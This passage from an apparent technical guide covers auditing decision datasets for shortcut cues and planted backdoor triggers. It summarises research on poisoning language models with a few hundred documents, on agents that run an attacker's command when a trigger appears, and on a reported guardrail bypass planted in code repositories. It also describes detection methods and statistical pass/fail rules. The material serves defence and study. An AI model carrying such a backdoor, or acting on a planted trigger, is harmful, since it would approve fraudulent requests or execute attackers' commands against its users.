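On the compliance test, eight of the nine published versions did worse than guessing. The one that scored 0.032 almost always rated the wrong answers as more truthful, so it had apparently learned to recognise obedience to instructions. The ninth scored 0.956. Its developers had reversed its output because that worked better in their own tests, and it got every comparison wrong on the persona test.

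The new detector's training data included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. For these questions, the false answer followed the instruction and was also the more probable one, so the detector could not use compliance or probability as a substitute for truth. Its perfect scores are unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with these tests in mind.

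In a separate, more informative test, the researchers collected 8,916 answers from models acting either as ordinary assistants or as characters such as a flat-earther. In the original data, the instruction to play a character revealed that the answer was false. When true and false answers both followed the same character instruction, the "Did you lie?" detector's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while the new detector's score barely changed, from 0.980 to 0.976.

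Passing a counter-cue test shows only that a model doesn't rely on the cue in that test. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector was nearly perfect on all three concept tests but scored 0.171 when the true and false answers shared a character instruction. It must have relied on something that the three tests didn't cover.

#### Checking what the model knew before training

A model can also fail a counter-cue test because of a tendency it had before it was trained on the dataset. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on two tasks with planted cues. In one, a model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the cue was a user's opinion of the solution at the end of the prompt. In the other, it decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was the person's gender. One value of each cue appeared in 95% of the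 training cases with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test cases reversed these percentages. The table shows the average AUC on the test, with ranges covering two fine-tuning methods.

| Task and cue | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the cue | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics, user's opinion | 0.113 | 0.062–0.077 | 0.688–0.791 |
| Attorney or paralegal, gender | 0.762 | 0.271–0.378 | 0.938–0.945 |

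After training with the cue, the models did very badly on both tasks. On mathematics, they had scored only 0.113 before fine-tuning because they already tended to agree with the user, and the dataset made that habit slightly worse. On the biographies, their score fell from 0.762 to below 0.4, which is much clearer evidence that the dataset taught them the shortcut. A tester should run the same test on the model before training. The balanced version shows that a better dataset could have weakened even the habit the models started with.

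For the account dataset, the natural counter-cue cases are the 45 approve messages that contain "urgent". The tester can compare how often the model wrongly escalates these messages with how often it wrongly escalates approve messages without the word, using cross-validation to score only messages the model hasn't trained on. With only 45 cases, the standard error could be as high as 7.5 points, so the test would miss a moderate effect. The difference could also come from something else that urgent requests have in common. The 200 edited cases avoid that problem because each case serves as its own comparison.

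### How reliance grows with the strength of the cue

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) varied the strength of a cue while keeping the task the same. Singh trained Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, each with about 1 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the examples, Singh put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case, leaving the rest unchanged.

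When trained without the cue, Llama classified 93.2% of ordinary test reviews correctly and Gemma 91.8%. When 99% of the training reviews carried the cue, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 49.0% and Gemma's to 60.2%. The decline was not gradual. The table gives the gap in accuracy between test reviews with the cue and ordinary ones.

| Training reviews with the cue | Gap for Llama, in points | Gap for Gemma, in points |
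|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| 95% | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| 99% | 51 | 39 |

At 99%, only 20 of the 2,000 training reviews lacked the cue, so few examples required the models to learn anything else. A model that treated all lower-case text as positive would be right on nearly all the training reviews and about half of the ordinary test reviews, which is close to Llama's result. With 10,000 training reviews at the same 99%, 100 lacked the cue, and Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 69.6%. Gemma's was 61.2%, almost the same as before, so adding more data of the same kind does not reliably fix the problem.

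The kind of cue also mattered. In another experiment, Singh put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. At 99%, Gemma still classified 84.2% of ordinary reviews correctly, yet a classifier that read the models' internal activations identified the prefix almost perfectly. Finding a cue inside a model therefore does not show that the model's decisions depend on it. The main figures come from single training runs of small models, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones.

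"Urgent" is a much weaker cue than any of these. By the formula above, removing it should reverse only decisions that start with a probability below 78%. Some cues, such as gender in the biographies, take one form in 95% of one label's cases and 5% of the other's. Switching the form of such a cue shifts the log-odds by 2 × ln 19 = 5.9, enough to reverse any decision that starts below 99.7%. A model trained on such data could therefore follow the cue even when other evidence strongly favors the right decision.

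## Looking for rare triggers planted on purpose

The cues tested so far were common enough to raise a probe's average score, but a backdoor can depend on far fewer cases. Suppose six of the account dataset's 1,200 cases contain the same reference string, and all six are labeled "approve". If a model learned that the string means approval, a fraudster who knew the string could use it to get a request approved.

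### Why average scores miss the string

Random guessing gets about three of the six cases right, so a probe that uses the string gains only about three correct answers in 1,200. That gain of 0.25 percentage points is far smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points.

Testing the string itself does not work much better. If the string had nothing to do with the label, all six cases would have the same label with probability 2 × (½)⁶ = 1/32, or about 0.03. That is below the usual 5% cut-off, but a dataset can contain thousands of rare strings. Among 5,000 harmless strings that each appear in six unrelated cases, about 156 would have only one label by chance. After the correction for many tests described earlier, a lone real trigger among 5,000 strings would need a *p*-value below 0.05/5,000 = 0.00001, so it would have to appear in at least 18 cases, all with the same label.

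Measuring shortcut sensitivity helps only once the tester knows which string to edit, and ordinary test cases won't reveal a planted trigger because they don't contain it.

### How few poisoned examples an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage of the training data an attacker controls, which is how researchers used to describe these attacks. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model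 and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is how developers usually use decision datasets. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In some runs, 20 were enough. A builder therefore can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute a trigger.

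Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the main experiments used a simple, low-stakes behaviour and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour. They trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger for which an agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

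| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Tests of normal behaviour gave no reason to suspect the poisoned models. On an ordinary test of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents issued the command 0.0% of the time. After initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

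Even a test that includes the trigger can miss a backdoor if it runs each prompt only once. A 10.5% rate of seeing the backdoor at least once in 32 tries is compatible with an average chance of only about 0.35% per try.

This attack needed far more poisoned text than the one that produced gibberish. The lowest poisoning rate Hu and colleagues tried was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, so a rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the matching run at the full rate. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

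The two studies also had different results on whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor. It removed the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in initial training, but the strongest backdoor in the agent study was as effective after three stages of clean training as after the first. A buyer therefore can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor.

None of these experiments shows that six cases would be enough. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of program code always succeeded when 1% of the training data was poisoned, which would be 12 cases in the account dataset. But the six cases may be part of a larger attack if the buyer combines the dataset with others from the same supplier.

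### Checking where each batch came from

The first step is to check the records of where each case came from, because a case's supplier can be more informative than its text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends combining filters for poisoned content with auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. It describes a 2025 incident in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, also warns about poisoned datasets and models.

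For each batch of cases, the tester should find out who supplied it, who could edit it and who assigned the labels. The builder should keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If a file no longer matches its hash, someone has changed it since delivery.

These records can make six cases much more informative. Suppose the account dataset arrived in 12 batches of 100, and all six cases with the reference string came from one batch. If the string were scattered at random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 250,000, low enough to remain significant after correcting for 5,000 strings.

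However, strings often cluster for innocent reasons, such as a supplier using its own reference format. The tester should therefore compare the six labels with those in the rest of the batch. If 90 of the batch's 100 cases have the label approve, six chosen at random would all be approve about 52% of the time, and the one-sided labels would be very weak evidence of a planted trigger.

The next step is to apply the decision rule to the six cases without looking at their labels. Suppose all six messages conflict with their records, so the correct decision is escalate. If 2% of the dataset's labels were wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all six labels were wrong would be 0.02⁶, or less than one in a billion. That is much stronger evidence than the original 1 in 32, but it doesn't prove intent, because one careless worker could have mislabelled all six.

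Correct labels would not rule out the string as a planted trigger, since the clean-label attacks described earlier don't require wrong labels. The tester would then need to check what a model learns from the string.

### Scanning for rare strings with one-sided labels

In practice, the tester doesn't start with a suspicious string. A program can search for candidates in five steps:

1. Divide every message, record and reasoning text into words, codes and short phrases, and add the metadata values.
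2. Merge variants, such as the same code with different spacing or capitals, and make any invisible characters visible.
3. Count the cases that contain each string, treating rewordings of one request as a single case.
4. Keep the strings that appear in, say, 3 to 30 cases and have the same label in at least 90% of them.
5. Put a string near the top of the list if it has no role in the decision rule, comes mostly from one batch, or appears in cases whose labels break the rule.

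A person reviews the strings the scan lists, so a string doesn't have to pass a significance test to be included. A reviewer can read 156 strings and dismiss most of them quickly. A surname shared by six customers is unremarkable, but a reference number should normally belong to one request, so finding the same number in six requests is odd whatever their labels.

A search for planted triggers has to cover ordinary text as well as strange text. Souly and colleagues note that filters for improbable words can raise many false alarms, because real data is full of anomalies. Such filters would also miss triggers made of ordinary text, which were more effective in the agent study. After the first stage of clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent reacted to such a trigger almost equally often whether the trigger's exact wording had appeared in the poisoned documents (92.2%) or not (92.0%).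 An attacker's examples may therefore not share one exact string, and a scan that counts each version separately could miss all of them.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned text, and that checking an agent's actions before it carries them out is the more practical defence. The buyer of a decision dataset can search more easily than someone filtering web text, because 1,200 cases are few enough to read in full.

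### Looking for outliers inside a trained model

Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned cases by examining the internal representations of a model trained on the suspect data. A representation is the long list of numbers the model produces when it reads a case. The model may approve most requests because the message matches the record, but approve the poisoned ones because they contain the trigger string. The representations of the two groups may then differ even though the decisions are the same.

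Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its last internal layer for every case.
2. Separate the cases by label and compress each representation to about ten numbers.
3. Divide each label's cases into two clusters of similar representations.
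4. Retrain the model without a suspicious cluster and see how the new model labels the cases in it.

The last step is necessary because the clustering program always returns two clusters, even for clean data. If the new model gives most of the removed cases a different label, those cases are probably poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by adding a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelling them negative. When these made up 10% of the negative class, the method separated them from the genuine reviews perfectly. This is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the account dataset, where the six cases are only 1% of the 600 labelled approve.

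Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each case an outlier score instead:

score = ((*r* − *r̄*) · *v*)²

Here *r* is the case's representation, *r̄* is the average for its label, and *v* is the direction in which that label's representations vary most. Poisoned cases with unusual representations can cause much of this variation and therefore get high scores.

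The method removes 1.5 times as many cases from each label as the tester thinks could be poisoned. If the tester allows for six poisoned cases, it removes nine approve cases and nine escalate cases, at least 12 of which are clean. In a set with 5,000 pictures per class and 250 poisoned pictures, removing the highest-scoring pictures and retraining brought the backdoor's success rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a clean model.

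The mathematics shows why rarer triggers are harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance between their average representations is at least

σ√(6/ε),

where ε is the poisoned share and σ is an upper limit on each group's standard deviation in any direction. The required distance is about 11σ when 5% of a label's cases are poisoned and 24σ when 1% are. The method may work at shorter distances, but the guarantee no longer applies.

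Later results were mixed, and some poisoned data has passed data-level checks. In most trials in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images. False alarms are also a problem. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering rated many sets of clean images as more suspicious than sets with backdoor samples. Both methods are useful for choosing cases to read, but a dataset shouldn't pass just because they found nothing.

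### How many of the flags are right

Even an accurate screen will mostly flag clean cases when poisoned ones are rare. Suppose a screen catches five of the six cases with the reference string and wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,194. It will flag 5 + 12 = 17 cases, and only five of them (29%) will contain the string. The table shows how this percentage changes with the false-alarm rate.

| Clean cases flagged | False alarms | All flags | Share that are right |
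|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 6 | about 80% |
| 1% | about 12 | about 17 | 29% |
| 5% | about 60 | about 65 | 8% |

The number of flags, 17, can't show whether the dataset contains a backdoor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a clean dataset would produce about 12 flags, and that number would often vary by three or four by chance, so 17 is not clearly higher.

The features that the flagged cases share are more informative. The reference string appears in 0.5% of the dataset, so 17 randomly chosen cases would be unlikely to include it even once, and extremely unlikely to include it five times. The tester can then search for the string, which also finds the sixth case that the screen missed. A screen may also flag several cases from one harmless but unusual template, so the tester still has to check the batch and apply the decision rule.

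### Trying to recover the trigger from a trial model

The most direct check is to train a trial model on the dataset and see whether a suspicious string changes its decisions. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of finding triggers on about 800 models with planted backdoors. It assumed the defender had the model and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but did not have the training data.

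The simplest method, a token look-up, was the most successful. It inserted each of about 24,000 random vocabulary items, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the items by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods for constructing the trigger mathematically never found it, but they produced other strings that caused the same behaviour.

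The look-up could succeed only because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. That is an optimistic assumption for a model of unknown origin. But someone testing a dataset has the training text and can list every string in it, which will include the trigger if the trigger is a fixed string.

A high rank still doesn't prove that a candidate is a planted trigger. On one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label, so its rank didn't set it apart. On another model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues removed most such false candidates with a second measure, based on how strongly a string suppresses the part of the model responsible for its normal behaviour. They kept nearly all the planted triggers, but used a looser cut-off in their results (0.80) than in their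 description of the method (0.70), so the false-alarm rate on new models is uncertain.

For the account dataset, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Train a trial model in the same way as the final one.
2. Collect 150 new requests whose correct decision is escalate and which the model does escalate.
3. Insert each string from the scan that mostly has the label approve, and count how many decisions change to approve.
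4. Repeat with a neutral string of the same length as a control.
5. If a string stands out, retrain without the cases that contain it and test it again.

For strings that mostly have the label escalate, the tester would start with 150 correctly approved requests instead. Testing all 5,000 rare strings this way would take 750,000 decisions, while testing only the 156 with one-sided labels would take 23,400. If the reference string turned 120 of the 150 decisions into approvals and the neutral string turned three, the model would almost certainly have learned to respond to the reference string. If retraining without the six cases removed the effect, those cases would probably be its source.

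A negative result is weaker evidence, because models differ in how easily they learn a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest attacks that made a model call unsafe messages safe worked 70 to 100% of the time on five models but 15% on the sixth. In the agent study, larger models were more vulnerable, so a small trial model could fail to learn a trigger that the final model would learn. Most of the *ToxScreen* models were also trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, compared with 0.5% in the account dataset.

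Some triggers have no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases about a particular politician, and it also responded to the names of other politicians. So when several strings with related meanings appear near the top of the list, the tester should test the whole subject. Some of the other models responded to a writing style or to any discussion of a named person, which a list of strings may miss entirely.

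### Finding poisoning that has no trigger string

An attacker can also make a whole task the trigger, for example by making a model mention a certain product whenever it writes a poem. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. It ranks 141 tasks by how much the two models' next-word predictions differ, then collects 90 responses from each model for the three highest-ranked tasks. It flags a task if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's.

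The method named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and a wrong task for one. An attack counted as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of the model's responses. Only 53 attacks succeeded, and the method found 45 of them. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 models carried a successful attack, the method would find about eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 33 clean ones, so only about one in five of its flags would be correct.

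The comparison with the original model keeps false alarms low. When Sun and colleagues left it out and gave the method the right task, the method detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models instead of 64. But it also raised false alarms in 96 of 430 tests on clean models, up from none. Checking all 141 tasks instead of the top three also made the results worse. The method then flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones.

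The researchers excluded tasks with a fixed set of answers, so the method's success rate on a choice between approve and escalate has not been established. A tester could still try it on the written reasoning, where a planted phrase might recur. Attacks that poison only a few examples would still be hard to find. Even when given the right task, the method detected only 15 of the 36 models trained with ten poisoned examples, compared with 25 of the 36 trained with 50.

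## Setting the limit and deciding whether a dataset passes

The message-only probe scored 0.58 on the account dataset, and removing "urgent" changed the model's decisions 11 percentage points more often than a control edit did. A buyer's decision to accept the dataset should depend on the limit set for each number and how precisely the tester measured it.

Suppose the tester set two limits before testing: an accuracy of 0.55 for the message-only probe, and 5 points for shortcut sensitivity. Each measurement then gets one of three verdicts:

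- Fail, if the lower 95% bound is above the limit.
- Pass, if the upper 95% bound is below the limit.
- Inconclusive, if the limit lies between the two bounds.

The bounds are one-sided, so each is 1.645 standard errors from the measured value.

| Measurement | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-only probe, 1,200 cases | 0.58 | 0.557 | 0.603 | 0.55 | Fail |
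| Sensitivity to "urgent", 200 requests | 11 points | 6.7 | 15.3 | 5 | Fail |
| For comparison: a probe that scores 0.52 on 200 cases | 0.52 | 0.462 | 0.578 | 0.55 | Inconclusive |

The score in the last row is below the limit, but with so few cases the true accuracy could be as high as 0.578.

A dataset passes only if it passes every measurement. The tester doesn't have to correct for the number of probes when passing a dataset, because if one probe's true score is above its limit, the dataset has at most a 5% chance of passing that probe, however many others it passes. But extra probes do make a sound dataset more likely to fail by chance.

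An inconclusive result should not count as a pass. The tester can collect more cases, but should decide how many in advance, because someone who adds 100 at a time and stops at the first pass will pass too many datasets. If there are no more cases, the buyer has to reject the dataset or accept the risk in writing. It also helps to record why a result is inconclusive. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which sets six checks for benchmark audits, labels results that fall short with the problem, such as a scoring method that nobody has validated, which more cases won't fix.

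### Why "not significantly above chance" is the wrong rule

A common alternative is to pass a dataset if the probe's score is not significantly above chance, but testing fewer cases then makes it easier to pass. A score of 58 out of 100 has a *p*-value of about 0.07, so a builder whose dataset fails on 1,200 cases could pass it by testing only 100.

Correcting for multiple tests makes this rule even more lenient. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could recognise flawed engineering data from surface cues. One of the 12 checks gave an AUC of 0.72 with a *p*-value of 0.0089, which rose to 0.11 after correction. That AUC is about as high as TruthfulQA's, and the study sensibly reports it as a caveat even though it is no longer significant. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through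 file headers*, screened six public sets of breast X-rays without this correction, because it would make a safety screen more permissive.

With a large sample, the rule has the opposite fault of rejecting datasets for cues too weak to matter. The table applies both rules to results from Namjoo and colleagues, using an AUC limit of 0.55. It includes three datasets not described earlier: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), VitaminC (fact-checking) and ANLI (language inference).

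| Dataset | Texts | AUC | 95% interval | Significantly above chance | Three-way verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 3,676 | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 | Yes | Pass |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.525 | 0.505–0.546 | Yes | Pass |
| RTE | 277 | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 | No | Inconclusive |
| VitaminC | 54,012 | 0.550 | 0.548–0.552 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| ANLI | 2,132 | 0.559 | 0.534–0.584 | Yes | Inconclusive |
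| FEVER | 13,332 | 0.578 | 0.568–0.587 | Yes | Fail |

These intervals are two-sided, so they are slightly wider than the rule requires, but one-sided bounds would give the same verdicts. RTE is the only dataset that would pass under the significance rule, and it has by far the fewest texts. VitaminC is inconclusive despite its size because its score is almost exactly at the limit.

### What to fix before testing

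Choices other than the limit can also change whether a dataset passes. Toufah and colleagues wrote down their limit before running most of their tests. Work on a dataset had to stop if a classifier given only non-diagnostic information, such as image width and height, predicted the diagnosis with an AUC above 0.60. They didn't specify whether the limit applied to a single split or to an average over several. For one group of images in the CBIS-DDSM dataset, the AUC averaged 0.635 over 20 splits but was 0.588 on the official split. They used the average, which made the group fail, and they disclose that they made this choice after seeing the results.

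The tester should therefore write down the probe and its settings, the statistic, how related cases are kept together, which cases to leave out and how many to test. The tester can also convert the limit into a count. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026), from a different field, required the upper 95% bound on its false-alarm rate to be below 1%, and its plan stated in advance that this allowed at most eight false alarms. The main checks all met the target, with bounds of 0.850% or less. One secondary check had a bound of 1.015%, which could not be rounded down to a pass because the target was already in writing.

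The account dataset fails the message-only probe, which got 696 of the 1,200 cases right. A score of 631 or fewer is a pass, and 689 or more is a fail.

### How many cases a verdict needs

The tester needs fewer cases when the true score is further from the limit. The table shows this for a limit of 0.55, balanced labels and independent cases.

| Cases | Passes at or below | Fails at or above | Chance of passing if the true accuracy is 50% | Chance of failing if it is 58% |
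|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49.0% | 61.0% | 42% | 22% |
| 600 | 51.5% | 58.3% | 78% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 52.6% | 57.4% | 97% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 53.8% | 56.2% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 200 cases, a dataset passes only if the probe does worse than guessing, so the result would usually be inconclusive even for a dataset with no cue. With 1,200 cases, a dataset with no cue will almost always pass, but one with a true score of 0.58 would have about a one-in-three chance of not failing.

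Testing shortcut sensitivity takes fewer cases because it compares two edits of the same request. Suppose a model ignores "urgent", and 4% of its decisions change only under the first edit and another 4% only under the second. With 200 requests, the model has about an 80% chance of passing a limit of 5 percentage points.

To allow for related cases, Han and colleagues calculate the effective number of groups as

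*K* = (Σ *n*)² / Σ *n*²,

where *n* is the number of cases in each group and the sums run over all groups. One of their sets had 436 records in 30 groups, but a single group held 76% of the records, and *K* was below 2. They required at least 20, and called comparisons that fell short inconclusive.

If the account dataset consisted of 1,000 unrelated messages and 200 rewordings of one request, *K* would be 1,200²/(1,000 + 200²), or about 35. In the worst case, the probe gets all 200 rewordings right or all of them wrong, and its score is then as uncertain as one from 35 unrelated messages. Counting the reworded request once would avoid this.

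### Planting a cue first

A broken probe would pass every dataset, so the tester should first check that the probe can find a cue of known size. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding patterns in genetic sequences, treats an empty result as informative only if the tool can recover a planted effect of comparable size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also used planted signals, because some of its main findings were that an effect was absent, and a faulty measurement would have produced the same result.

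For the message-only probe, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the dataset and shuffle the labels, so that nothing in the messages predicts them.
2. Train the probe on this copy and confirm that it scores about 0.50. A higher score suggests a fault, such as test labels reaching the training folds.
3. Add "thanks in advance" to 150 messages whose new label is escalate and 30 whose new label is approve. A rule based on this phrase alone would be right 60% of the time.
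4. Train the probe again and apply the verdict rule.

Suppose the probe scores 0.59. Its lower bound is 0.567, so the copy fails, as it should. If the probe had scored 0.52, it would have missed most of the planted cue, and a pass on the real labels would be weak evidence that the dataset is clean.

A fixed phrase is easier to find than a cue spread over many words, so the tester should repeat the check with a subtler cue, for example by having a language model make 180 messages slightly more formal. The tester should also check the evidence shuffle, and can do so on a dataset whose labels clearly depend on the evidence, as Shao did with FEVER.

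### Where a limit comes from

Ideally, the tester sets the limit by measuring harm. The tester trains models on copies of the dataset with cues of different strengths, tests them on cases where the cue points to the wrong answer, and finds the strength at which the models make more errors than the buyer can accept.

Namjoo and colleagues provide part of such a measurement. They trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers, once on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs and once on a pruned set of 476, and tested them on the 131 pairs they had written to reverse TruthfulQA's cues. Five of the nine were significantly more accurate on these pairs after training on the pruned set. For example, the accuracy of the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, whereas training it on random sets of 476 pairs gave an average of 24.2%. On the 131 neutral pairs, none of the nine changed significantly.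 The cues in the full set were therefore harmful, but the study compared only two levels (AUCs of 0.715 and 0.528), so the results can't show where between them to set a limit.

Shortcut sensitivity is easier to convert into an estimate of harm. If a company receives 10,000 requests a month and 15% of them contain "urgent", as in the account dataset, a sensitivity of 5 points means the word alone changes about 75 decisions a month. At 11 points, it changes about 165. The company can then decide how many it would tolerate. The message-only score can't be converted this way, because a model that also reads the record may ignore the cue. The limit of 0.55 is a precaution for models not yet trained.

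The builder may also have to delete cases to meet a stricter limit. The table shows how many of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs Namjoo and colleagues could keep at different targets.

| Highest AUC allowed | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 766 |
| 0.60 | 598 |
| 0.55 | 492 |
| 0.53 | 476 |
| 0.51 | 401 |
| 0.50 | 335 |

Going from 0.55 to 0.53 removes only 16 more pairs, while going from 0.53 to 0.51 removes another 75. These numbers depend on the pruning method, which doesn't always keep the largest possible set of pairs. Deletion also widens the confidence interval, so a builder who prunes heavily may have too few cases left to show that the dataset passes.

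Without evidence on harm or cost, the tester has to use a conventional limit. Toufah and colleagues defend their limit of 0.60 on the grounds that it was 4.6 standard deviations above chance, judged by the largest variation they saw between repeated splits, and that it corresponds to a fairly small difference between the two labels. They also recalculated every verdict with limits of 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, so that readers can see which verdicts depend on the limit. Anyone who uses a conventional limit should also recalculate the verdicts with other limits.

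### Published limits compared

Three published limits on AUC differ considerably in strictness. The third column expresses each limit as the distance between the two labels' average probe scores, in standard deviations, assuming each label's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Source | Highest AUC allowed | Difference in standard deviations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
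| Namjoo and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.528 after pruning |
| Toufah and colleagues, breast X-rays | 0.60 | 0.36 | Three of six datasets exceeded it |
| Han and colleagues, *ChainCheck* | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.568 |

Under the same assumption, the account dataset's accuracy limit of 0.55 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. A tester who copies a limit from elsewhere should check whether it applies to accuracy or AUC.

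Namjoo and colleagues chose a limit of 0.53 so that the pruned set would be at the edge of what their test could detect, and the pruned set's *p*-value was 0.048. The limit therefore depends on the size of the dataset, because a larger one would make a weaker cue detectable. The pruned set's AUC was 0.528, with an interval from 0.503 to 0.557. Because that interval includes 0.53, the result would be inconclusive under the three-way rule even with their own limit.

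The reported AUC is also the statistic that the pruning optimised. The procedure removed pairs until the AUC fell to 0.53, then restored any pairs that could be put back without raising it above that level, so a result just under 0.53 was guaranteed. Namjoo and colleagues mark the figure as a post-selection estimate. Independent evidence would have to come from a probe that was not used in the pruning.

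*ChainCheck* set a limit of 0.65 for a classifier that saw only surface features, such as length and word overlap. The classifier's result on 463 pairs passed. It also passes under the three-way rule, because the upper bound would be roughly 0.60 if the pairs were independent. Cases built by deleting passages instead of editing them scored 0.922 or more and would have failed. An earlier version of the test grouped related examples wrongly and gave 0.608, which still passed, but the error would have changed the verdict if the limit had been 0.60.

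More seriously, this classifier couldn't detect the edits. The language-model scorer described earlier reached 0.997 on another set of pairs made by the same kind of editing. The scores aren't directly comparable because the sets differ, but a pass at 0.65 clearly didn't rule out a near-perfect cue.

The X-ray screen applies its limit to the measured score, without a confidence bound. One subset of the CMMD dataset passed with an AUC of 0.581 on 331 test cases. The upper confidence bound on that AUC is about 0.63, so the result would have been inconclusive under the three-way rule. Toufah and colleagues describe their limit as a screening rule rather than a statistical test. A screening rule is reasonable for deciding what to investigate but not for declaring a dataset sound.

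### A four-part audit of seven educational datasets

Some audits give a grade instead of a verdict. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, examined seven public datasets for predicting outcomes such as exam results, dropout and lecture quality. Each dataset had to pass four checks with a simple linear model:

- Baseline gap: the model makes smaller errors than always predicting the average, in at least 90% of random splits.
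- Split instability: the standard deviation of its error across splits is smaller than its average improvement over that baseline.
- Null separation: it does significantly better than with shuffled labels in at least 80% of the splits tested.
- Metadata adequacy: it keeps at least half its R² when tested on whole groups, such as schools or courses, that it hasn't trained on.

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average outcome. Instability in the table is the standard deviation divided by the average improvement, so a value of 1 or more fails.

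| Dataset | Rows | Splits better than baseline | Instability | Splits better than shuffled labels | R², random splits | R², new groups | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 32,593 | 100% | 0.010 | 100% | 0.471 | 0.410 | Strong (4/4) |
| Dropout | 3,630 | 100% | 0.021 | 100% | 0.651 | 0.527 | Strong (4/4) |
| xAPI-Edu | 480 | 100% | 0.124 | 100% | 0.614 | 0.484 | Strong (4/4) |
| Entrance Exam | 666 | 100% | 0.117 | 100% | 0.438 | −0.060 | Mostly passing (3/4) |
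| UCI Student | 649 | 100% | 0.363 | 100% | 0.242 | −0.097 | Mostly passing (3/4) |
| Higher Ed | 145 | 83% | 0.895 | 73% | 0.041 | −8.79 | Partial (1/4) |
| MM-TBA | 186 | 80% | 2.212 | 23% | −0.067 | No groups recorded | Fragile (0/4) |

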